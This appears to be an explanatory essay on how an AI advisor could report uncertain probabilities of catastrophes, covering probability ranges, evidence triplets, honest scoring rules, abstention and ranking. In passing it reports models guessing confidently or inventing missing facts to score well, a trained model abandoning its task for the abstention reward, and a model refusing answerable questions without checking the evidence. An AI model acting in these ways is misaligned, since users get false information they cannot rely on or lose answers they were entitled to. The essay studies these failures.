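Yang and colleagues ranked ten methods on each of these six tests. The range prompt had the best average rank, 2.33, compared with 2.67 for ranges from five runs of the same model, 3.67 for possibility values and 4.17 for plain confidence. The ranks make the advantage look more general than it is, because the range prompt was better by 0.046 on average for Gemini but by only 0.004 for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025. Still, asking for a range takes about the same resources as asking for plain confidence, so even a small gain requires little extra.

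### Why known answers are a poor guide to catastrophes

These tests depend only on which ranges are wider than others. If the models had made every range a hundred times narrower, all the figures in the table would be the same. The results are evidence that a model gives wider ranges on questions it is more likely to get wrong, but they aren't evidence that the ends of the ranges are in the right places. For C, the grant-maker needs to know whether the top of the range should be 0.25 or 0.05.

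A model's ignorance about trivia also differs from everyone's ignorance about catastrophes. The answer to a trivia question is usually in the model's training text, and a wide range means that the model didn't retain it. No text contains the probability of C. But the model may have retained other people's estimates very well, and it could give a narrow range around those for the same reason that it is confident about who hosted a World Cup.

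One of the tests shows how this could happen. Yang and colleagues compared each model's answers with how often the questions and answers appear together in a large body of text. The range prompt's score tracked the gap between the two best answers. Comparing answers with text frequency is sensible for trivia, where the most common answer is usually right. For extinction, it would mean treating a model as well informed if it repeated what people most often write.

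Yang and colleagues assume that a model's stated uncertainty is roughly rational and admit that they can't fully verify this. A more relevant test would use problems in which the evidence determines the range. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a model should give 1/3 for red and a range of 0 to 2/3 for blue. Passing would at least show that a model can work out a range from stated evidence, although the evidence about C is far less tidy.

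### Training one model five ways

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, compute ranges from five versions of one language model instead of asking the model to state them. They make each version by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model while leaving its original weights alone. The five adapters learn from the same data with different settings and different random samples of it. Each version gives every possible answer a probability, and the lowest and highest probabilities for an answer become the ends of its range.

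The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. If one answer has a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and its only rival has 0.2 to 0.4, the system commits to the first. If the rival has 0.2 to 0.55, the system returns both. On multiple-choice questions, three small open models committed 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On questions about a passage of text, they committed 31% to 48% of the time with the correct passage and 4% to 8% of the time when the researchers swapped in the wrong one.

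Manchingal and colleagues also tested whether the endpoints of the ranges were accurate. They grouped answers by confidence and checked whether the share of correct answers in each group fell inside that group's range. It did in 24 of 30 groups. Most of the misses were among the most confident answers, where five adapters slightly overstated their agreement.

These ranges are only as wide as the differences between the adapters. Adding adapters can widen a range but never narrow it, and it can't reveal a mistake that all of them inherit from the original model. Training can make the adapters agree. With Google's Gemma model, the system committed on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones, because safety training had made refusal the natural answer for every adapter. If a developer had trained a model to give a moderate estimate of extinction risk, its adapters would probably give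 similar estimates, and the range would be narrow whatever the evidence.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a grant-maker who uses a commercial chatbot can ask it for a range but can't train five versions of it.

### Errors that models share

The grant-maker could ask chatbots from several companies and use the lowest and highest answers as the range. This works well only if the chatbots make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on one collection of benchmark results, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% on another. More accurate models had more errors in common, so using better models may not provide more independent opinions.

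Using models from different companies may not help much. In that study, models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often than models from different companies did. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which examines models that grade other models' answers, found that graders from different companies were about as correlated as graders from the same one.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. This is a reason to report the lowest and highest answers instead of an average, since an outlier may be right.

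For a catastrophe, though, even the extremes can be much too close together. Suppose the best estimate from the evidence is 0.01, but every model relies on the same survey and is therefore ten times too high. If each model also has its own error of up to 20% in either direction, the answers will run from 0.08 to 0.12. The spread comes only from the models' individual errors, because the shared error raises every answer by the same factor. The close agreement between the models in Kauk's survey could also be due to a shared error.

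### Asking for the evidence on each side

Lohn suggests keeping the question about probability and adding two more: how strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The answers go into a triplet, [for, against, ignorance], whose three parts add up to 1. Then

- Belief = for
- Plausibility = for + ignorance = 1 − against
- probability = for / (for + against).

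For the die with one star and two blanks showing, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives the same Belief (1/6), Plausibility (4/6) and probability (1/3) as before. If the hidden faces turn out to be one star and two blanks, the triplet becomes [2/6, 4/6, 0], and all three measures are 1/3. You now know all six faces instead of three, but the probability hasn't changed because its formula doesn't include ignorance.

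The same thing can happen with the "concerned" group's 0.25 probability of an AI catastrophe. Lohn gives two triplets that would each produce it.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

With [0.25, 0.75, 0], the evidence is complete and mostly points away from catastrophe. More research would be a waste of money, and the grant-maker should either pay for protection against a known one-in-four risk or accept it. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], there is almost no evidence either way. Research could change the estimate completely, so it would be rash to commit the whole budget to this risk now. An advisor that reports only 0.25 in both cases gives the grant-maker no way to tell them apart.

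Lohn also shows that two groups can disagree hugely about probability while agreeing about the case for catastrophe. The skeptics' 0.001 could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 0.25 from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Belief is 0.0005 in both, and the groups differ only about the evidence against and how much they don't know. In reality their Beliefs probably differed too, because the concerned group found it persuasive that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics stressed that sweeping changes tend to be slow. But nobody can tell how much their Beliefs differed without asking the extra questions.

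The formula for probability gives odd results when the evidence is thin. A triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999] gives a probability of 1, because there is a little evidence for the catastrophe and none against. Splitting the ignorance equally between "yes" and "no" would instead give about 0.5 for that triplet, and 0.499 rather than 0.25 for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Belief and Plausibility are the more useful part of the answer, and converting them into one number reintroduces the problem they were meant to solve.

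An analyst can also use a triplet to discount an unreliable source. If an expert's answer is [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the first two parts shrink to 0.06 and 0.24, and ignorance rises to 0.7. The probability is still 0.2, but Plausibility rises from 0.2 to 0.76. A grant-maker could discount a language model's answer in the same way, but would have no track record on extinction to use in estimating the model's reliability.

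Lohn had not yet seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk. The new questions may produce less accurate answers than asking for a probability, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities and the strength of evidence is just as hard to quantify. But the questions have one clear advantage with a language model, because a reader can check the evidence the model lists on each side, even if the numbers attached to it are guesses.

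### When sources conflict

Combining triplets from several sources is the weakest part of the method. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on which combination rule the analyst chooses.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
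| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Yager's rule and Dempster's rule both multiply each part of one triplet by each part of the other. If the remainder means certainty of no catastrophe, the experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.03, and agree on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule drops it and scales up the other weights to total 1.

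The two rules give very different results for catastrophe C. If the skeptics' triplet is [0.001, 0.999, 0] and the concerned group's is [0.25, 0.75, 0], Dempster's rule gives C a probability of about 0.0003. This is lower than either group's estimate because the rule treats the groups as independent sources of evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.00025 and a Plausibility of 0.25.

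Neither rule really applies here, because the two groups had considered many of the same arguments. For people who assess the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of the two groups' odds. That gives about 0.018, roughly 50 times the result from Dempster's rule. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming. An advisor can avoid it by listing each source's triplet separately.

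### Why 0 to 1 always passes

Developers can improve a model's probabilities by grading its forecasts and rewarding good grades. It would be natural to train ranges the same way, starting with calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen is at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. If an advisor gives 1,000 separate events the same range as B, 0.002 to 0.03, between 2 and 30 of them should happen.

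As Höltgen notes, a forecaster who always answers "0 to 1" passes this test whatever happens, since the number of events can't be below 0 or above 1,000. For a single event, it is the only answer that is sure to pass. C's range of 0.001 to 0.25 fails whether or not the event happens, because it contains neither 0 nor 1. A model rewarded only for this kind of calibration would learn to give ranges too wide to be useful.

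If developers also reward narrow ranges, a model with poor evidence can improve its grade by reporting a narrower range than its evidence supports. Developers need the equivalent of a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score when they report their honest range. Several mathematical results show that no ordinary scoring rule can give forecasters this incentive.

### The impossibility results

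*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that a scoring rule can ensure honest ranges are never at a disadvantage only by giving every report the same score. The proof assumes that an honest report counts as best only if its expected score is at least as high as that of any alternative under every probability distribution in the credal set.

If a forecaster's honest range is 0 to 1, the committee includes one member who is certain of catastrophe and another who is certain there will be none. For a scoring rule to make honesty a best report, both members must expect "0 to 1" to score at least as well as any other report, so it must do so whether or not the catastrophe happens. A forecaster whose honest range is 0.001 to 0.25 could then report "0 to 1" and never score worse than by telling the truth. The truth can therefore be a best report only if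 it scores exactly the same as "0 to 1" in either outcome. This applies to every other range that leaves both outcomes open, so the rule must score all these ranges the same and cannot reward a forecaster for reporting the honest one.

Philosophers reached a related result by asking how accurate a range is, without any grader or payment. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, explain a version due to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, who built on work by Seidenfeld and colleagues. It makes three assumptions about the score:

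- A very small change in someone's beliefs changes the score only slightly.
- The score depends only on the beliefs and on what happens.
- If beliefs obey the laws of probability, no alternative scores better than they do in every possible outcome.

Therefore, for any range, some single probability gets exactly the same score whatever happens, and the reverse is also true. Someone who cares only about this score has no reason to give the range that matches their evidence instead of the single probability that scores the same.

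The problem remains even if accuracy is something more complicated than a single number, such as a set of numbers. The last two assumptions still imply that 0.5 is no better than "0 to 1" as an opinion about a coin that you know is fair, which Builes and colleagues find unacceptable. They imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a probability of 0.1 for intelligent life on other planets but who would enjoy believing in it. On one natural way of comparing sets of scores, she loses nothing by switching from 0.1 to "0 to 1", or by then switching from "0 to 1" to 0.9. An AI advisor could make the same two switches with the probability of a catastrophe.

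The philosopher Jason Konek avoids the result by rejecting the third assumption. On Konek's measures of accuracy, beliefs that obey the laws of probability can be less accurate than some alternative in every outcome. The drawback is that someone who values accuracy this way should sometimes refuse to match their probability to a known chance, even for a fair coin.

Builes and colleagues prefer to judge beliefs by the guesses they support. If you think rain is more likely than not, you have to guess "rain", and your belief is accurate if it rains. If your probability for rain is a range that extends both above and below 0.5, you may guess either way. Someone with a single probability would therefore expect to do worse by switching to such a range, so Delia's first move is irrational. But accuracy still gives her no reason to avoid her second move, from a range to a single number. This standard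 would stop an advisor from reporting a wide range when it has a good estimate, but not from inventing a precise estimate when it has only a range.

### Grading with a random weight

Singh and colleagues avoid their own result by including the person who will use the forecast. A decision-maker who receives a range has to combine its ends, perhaps by taking the midpoint or the top. If the forecaster knows which rule the decision-maker uses and receives a share of the benefit from the resulting decision, lying can't increase the expected payment, but some lies don't reduce it either. If the grant-maker always uses the midpoint, an advisor with an honest range of 0.001 to 0.25 can report 0.1255 and receive the same payment. If the grant-maker always uses the top, the bottom doesn't affect the payment, so the advisor can misreport it freely.

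The solution is to leave the forecaster unsure how the decision-maker will combine the range. Before the forecast, the decision-maker announces a probability distribution over the possible ways of combining it. After receiving the forecast, they draw one from this distribution and use it to grade the forecast.

With the Brier score, it works like this. The advisor reports a range from L to H. The grader draws a weight w, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and grades the number (1 − w)L + wH. The advisor's honest range runs from l to h, and it applies the same weight to that range when it works out what score to expect. As with single numbers, the expected penalty for a false report is the squared difference between the number graded and the honest one. Averaged over all weights, this is

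(a² + ab + b²) / 3, where a = L − l and b = H − h.

The penalty is zero only if a and b are both zero, so only the honest range gets the lowest penalty. For C, the average penalty is now 0.005 for reporting only the midpoint and 0.19 for reporting "0 to 1".

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to this method because the announced weights settle disagreements among the committee members, so the forecaster no longer needs them all to agree. The method's most questionable assumption is that the forecaster adopts those weights when judging its own prospects. An advisor that cared only about its worst expected score might still do better by reporting something other than its honest range.

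The advisor does best by reporting honestly only if two further conditions hold. Every weight must have some chance of being selected, because otherwise the advisor could misreport in ways that the grader would never notice. The decision must also be sensitive enough for different probabilities to lead to different actions. The Brier score meets this condition because the grader uses the number itself. A grant-maker's choice among three projects doesn't, because many different ranges would lead to the same grant and so the same reward.

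For rare catastrophes, the incentive to report honestly is also extremely weak. If the advisor's honest lower probability for C is 0.001 and it reports 0.00001, it understates the bottom of its range by a factor of 100, but the expected penalty is only about 0.0000003. The grader also has to wait to see whether C happens. Developers could use random weights to train models on questions that resolve within weeks and hope that the honesty carries over to questions about extinction. Singh and colleagues leave such applications to future research.

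## Declining to give a probability

An AI advisor that can't defend a number or a range can abstain. How much the grant-maker loses depends on what exactly the advisor declines:

- It can refuse the whole question and say only that it can't rank these catastrophes.
- It can refuse to give numbers but still give an order, such as C, then B, then A.
- It can rank only some pairs, putting A last and leaving B and C unranked.
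- It can say which evidence is missing, for example that nobody has tested whether people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's.

An advisor that ranks the three catastrophes without giving numbers claims more here than one that gives a probability range for each, even though the ranking looks more modest. The evidence doesn't settle whether C is more probable than B, so putting C first goes beyond it. An advisor that refuses to answer at all says too little, because the evidence clearly shows that A is the least probable.

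A bare "I don't know" also leaves out the reason. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing tests sort unanswerable questions by type but don't identify why a particular model can't answer. If nobody knows the probability of C, asking a better model won't help much. If the model has only failed to recall a published estimate, a web search will help. If the question didn't specify how severe an event has to be, the grant-maker can reword it. If a developer trained the model to avoid the subject, the refusal isn't evidence about the catastrophe. Some training methods therefore reward more than the refusal. *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, which trains models to abstain from underspecified requests and follow up with a clarification.

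### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away k points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p).

This is more than 0 only if p(1 + k) is more than k, so answering is worth the risk only if

p > k / (1 + k).

The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the threshold is again 0.75.

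If wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining earns no credit, the threshold for answering is 0, and even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, guessing a stranger's birthday gives a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

### How grading rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the incentive to guess is a major reason language models state falsehoods confidently. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains, and developers use these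 scores to choose between models and training methods.

The follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives a real example. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question on a test of factual knowledge and got more than three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

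*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also reports results for a simple safeguard on 4,326 questions from the same test. A model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. With the safeguard, GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Its average score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which means that its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would give GPT-5 a lower score with the safeguard than without it.

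Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the penalty for a wrong answer. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 paper.) Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 without the safeguard. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models tested scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The four were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025.

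Training can use the same kind of credit as a test, although it is easy to get wrong. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a small model 1 point for solving a maze, 0 for an error and c for walking to a safe square. With one common training method, the model headed for the safe square every time once c was 0.3 or more, and stopped trying to solve the maze. They fixed this by training models to maximise

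(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The first term falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training strongly pushes a model that always abstains to start answering again. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a language model trained this way and told to be careful made errors 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for one trained only on right answers. The careful model's success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower. It must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

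Another option is to let the model answer, then grade both the answer and its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the confidence. A model that has a chance p of being right, and states p, scores p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. This is never negative, so the model gains nothing by staying silent, but overstating its confidence lowers its average score. For the grant-maker, an honest "5% confident" is usually more useful than no answer. But both training methods need a way to check the answers, and nobody can check the probability of C.

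### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models abstain when they should. It tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that were unanswerable. Some of these left out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much medicine to give it. Others had a false premise, depended on personal opinion, were unclear, had answers that might have changed since the model's training, or had no known answer.

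Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. Allowing more reasoning generally made answers more accurate and abstention less common. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

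A comparison of published Tülu 3 models from several stages of training supports Kalai's explanation more directly. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then got worse after the last one, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify.

Models did much better on questions with no known answer, which are the closest to the grant-maker's. Several were nearly perfect on one such collection, but it has only 46 questions. The benchmark's definition of abstention also includes caveats and partial answers, so a reply like "about 10%, but this is very uncertain" could count as abstaining and would still give the grant-maker a figure of 10%. A small language model graded the responses, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

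As Arora and colleagues note, AbstentionBench also doesn't distinguish questions nobody could answer from ones that are too hard for the model. It can't show whether a model abstains on C because the evidence is poor or because the model can't follow the arguments.

### Answering a problem after recognising that it is unsolvable

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it fails to detect the flaw, or it may detect the flaw and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports many cases of the latter. The researchers gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked essential information and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so between 17% and 54% of the time. In other cases they invented the missing fact, such as a handling charge of $9.99, or repeated the same reasoning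 until they reached their output limit.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been going in circles, it now abstained correctly at some point. They also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether the problem was solvable. By the end of the reasoning, most of these classifiers were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about solvability that often didn't affect their answers.

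A method that watched for this signal and then prompted the model to consider abstaining raised correct abstention to between 61% and 78%. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. This is encouraging for AI advisors because it suggests that some failures to abstain are fairly easy to fix. But a classifier can learn from thousands of labelled examples to recognise mathematics problems that are unsolvable because a number is missing, and no comparable set exists for catastrophes. Poor evidence about C also still allows some conclusions.

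### Too many answers and too few

The models in these 2025 studies are now old, and current ones differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 67, with 79% right and therefore about 12% wrong. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, while Gemini 4 Argon does so only 4% of the time. If each wrong answer were penalized 9 points instead of 1, Claude's same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, which is lower than the 0 it would get for declining every question.

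However, a model can have a low rate of wrong answers without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes close to Gemini with 8% because it seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one.

Some of the newest models abstain too much. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models use satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed, and can reply "insufficient evidence" to any question. Ten models gave this reply in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. But GPT-6 Astra also gave it in 39% of runs on questions that asked what the images show, even though the evidence was sufficient. It usually did so without looking at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

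Whether this is too cautious depends on the penalty for errors. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol on the 41 recognition questions that need a map, each asked three times. The counts follow from the percentages that *EarthRecord* reports.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Total score, penalty 1 | Total score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 | 49 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 | 63 | 13 |

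GPT-6 Sol does better if the penalty is below about 1.6, and GPT-6 Astra does better above that. A grant-maker who would lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer should prefer GPT-6 Astra, the more cautious model, even though it gives far fewer right answers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates the two kinds of mistake by giving a model two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer among the options and one without. Abstaining is a mistake in the first version, and picking any answer is a mistake in the second.

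### Why the threshold doesn't fit a catastrophe

The answering threshold requires each answer to be either right or wrong. A probability of 0.05 for C is neither, since C could happen or not happen without showing that 0.05 was mistaken. If the grant-maker instead asked for a yes or no on whether people will permanently lose control of AI this century, "no" would have a 0.75 chance of being right even at the top of C's range. With a penalty of 3, an advisor could never expect to lose by answering "no", and the grant-maker would never learn that the risk might be one in four.

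Suppose the question is whether C is more probable than B. Spreading probability evenly over the ranges gave a 94%, 63% or 26% chance that it is, depending on the scale. With a penalty of 3, the advisor should answer "yes" on the first scale and abstain on the second. On the third, "no" has a 74% chance of being right, which is just below the threshold, so the advisor should abstain. Applying the threshold requires a single probability of being right, and the advisor has no good way to choose one, so the threshold can't determine whether to answer.

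The derivation also gives abstaining a score of 0, as if the grant-maker were no worse off without an answer. Suppose abstaining costs d points, because the grant-maker will then act on a worse guess. Answering is now worth the risk if p − k(1 − p) is more than −d, which means

p > (k − d) / (1 + k).

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, adding a penalty of 1 for silence lowers the threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.5. If the two penalties are equal, the advisor should always answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that how serious an error is depends on the context and that users rarely state a threshold.

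OpenAI's written guidance for its models leaves the threshold open too. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper, describes abstaining as part of humility, one of the company's core values, and says that errors are worse than abstentions. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The 2026 paper calls this ranking "vague". Any penalty above 0 satisfies it. With a penalty of 0.01, a model would answer whenever it was more than 1% confident, and with a penalty of 9, only when it was more than 90% confident. The ranking also has no obvious place for a range, or for an answer that ranks A last but doesn't rank B against C.

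### The case for giving policymakers no number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with a record of similar events, a theory of how the event would come about, or personal judgment.

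Estimates of asteroid risk can draw on both records and theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable basis for estimating AI risk, where the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it.

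That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a probability too low to distinguish from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high overall, because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

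Comparing track records doesn't settle whose judgment to trust, because errors about rare events barely affect a forecaster's score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never states less than 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate one to be 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score it would take about a trillion. These figures are so high partly because one forecaster may get luckier events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score, which is still far more than any forecaster is likely to answer.

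Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. A forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such a reason if the forecaster can't explain it. This applies much less to the grant-maker, who isn't forcing anyone to do anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. An AI advisor might therefore have good reason to decline when a minister asks for a number to justify a ban, and less reason when a foundation asks where to send its money.

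### What happens when the advisor says nothing

The most common reply is that people have to decide anyway. Suppose a grant would reduce the probability of either B or C by a tenth, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad. Funding work to prevent B then does more good only if B is more probable than C. A grant-maker who funds that work acts as if B were more probable, even if no one says so. This doesn't prove that the grant-maker believes it, since there may be other reasons to choose that work, such as a better team. But if an assumption will affect the decision, it is usually better to state it where others can criticise it.

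Declining to give a probability also tends to favour the status quo. If governments may restrict AI only after someone has justified a probability, and nobody can justify one, they will never restrict it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this asymmetry because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. This principle is reasonable for most laws but harder to defend for a catastrophe that may be irreversible. They grant that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, "it may be too late".

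A reader's comment under the essay objects that evidence too poor to support restrictions on AI development may also be too poor to rule them out. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a claim about probabilities that nobody can check.

The grant-maker can also get a number elsewhere, since the language models in Kauk's survey hardly ever refused to give one. A careful advisor that says nothing may only send the grant-maker to a less careful one, or to a half-remembered figure from the news. In terms of the threshold, this makes d large, which weakens the case for refusing the whole question.

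None of these replies requires the advisor to give a single number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader's comment adds that such policies should also do some good if the risk is high. To check both conditions, a government needs to know how low and how high the risk might reasonably be. An advisor that declines to choose between 0.001 and 0.25 for C, but reports both figures and who gave them, provides that information.

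## Turning ranges into a ranking

A grant-maker with a probability range for each catastrophe still has to decide which to put first. The ranges (0.000001 to 0.000002 for A, 0.002 to 0.03 for B and 0.001 to 0.25 for C) show only that A comes last. B and C both dominate A, meaning that each is more probable than A under every distribution in the credal set, but neither dominates the other.

A's place in the ranking doesn't depend on the exact figures. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research institute RAND for the US government, estimates that an asteroid about 3 kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly every 10 million years. That is a chance of about 0.00001 per century, which is still a hundredth of C's lowest probability.

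Dominance therefore gives a partial ranking, in which unranked pairs are not ties. Suppose the grant-maker adds a catastrophe D with a range of 0.0005 to 0.0015. B is clearly more probable than D, but C's range overlaps both. If "unranked" meant "equal", B would equal C and C would equal D, so B would equal D, which contradicts B being more probable. An advisor has to state which pairs it can order, because a numbered list with shared places would show unranked pairs as ties.

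The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that representing such options is one reason to use ranges. This is a fair defence of ranges as a description of belief, but a grant-maker with one budget still needs some way to choose.

### Rules that always give an order

Comparing the bottoms of the ranges puts B first, then C, then A. Comparing the tops puts C first, then B, then A. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of the two, which gives the top of each range a weight w and the bottom the rest:

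score = (1 − w) × lowest + w × highest.

B scores 0.002 + 0.028w and C scores 0.001 + 0.249w, so C scores higher when 0.221w is more than 0.001. Anyone who gives the tops of the ranges more than about 0.45% of the weight (w > 0.0045) will therefore put C first.

The case for C is weaker than this low threshold suggests. The threshold is low only because C's top is so far above everything else that a little weight on it outweighs the difference at the bottom. If the grant-maker mixes the logarithms of the probabilities instead, B scores the logarithm of 0.002 × 15^w and C the logarithm of 0.001 × 250^w, and C comes first only when w is above about 25%. Someone who cares about expected deaths has a reason to use the ordinary scale, since expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability. The evidence doesn't determine w on either scale.

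The worst-case and best-case rules also usually select a single option even under complete ignorance, as Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. With rules based on dominance, fewer options remain as the evidence improves, so readers can tell from the length of the list how much the evidence has settled. They can't tell from a complete ranking of A, B and C whether it comes from a century of records or from a choice of w.

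### When overlapping ranges hide an agreed order

Two risks can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap, as the example of accidental and engineered pandemics showed. In that example, one risk was part of the other, but people can also agree on the order of two separate risks. Suppose one country has twice as many high-security laboratories as another, and everyone agrees that the laboratories are equally risky but disagrees about how risky they are. The chance of an accidental release this century might then be 0.001 to 0.02 in the country with fewer laboratories and about 0.002 to 0.04 in the other. The ranges overlap, but every distribution in the credal set gives the country with more laboratories about twice the risk.

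Troffaes has a similar case with bets on a coin whose probability of heads, h, is between 0.28 and 0.7. The first bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, so its expected value is between 1.12 and 2.8. The second pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so its expected value is between about 0.93 and 2.78. The two ranges are almost the same, but the first bet is better for every possible h, because its expected value is higher by 0.3 − 0.4h, which is positive whenever h is below 0.75.

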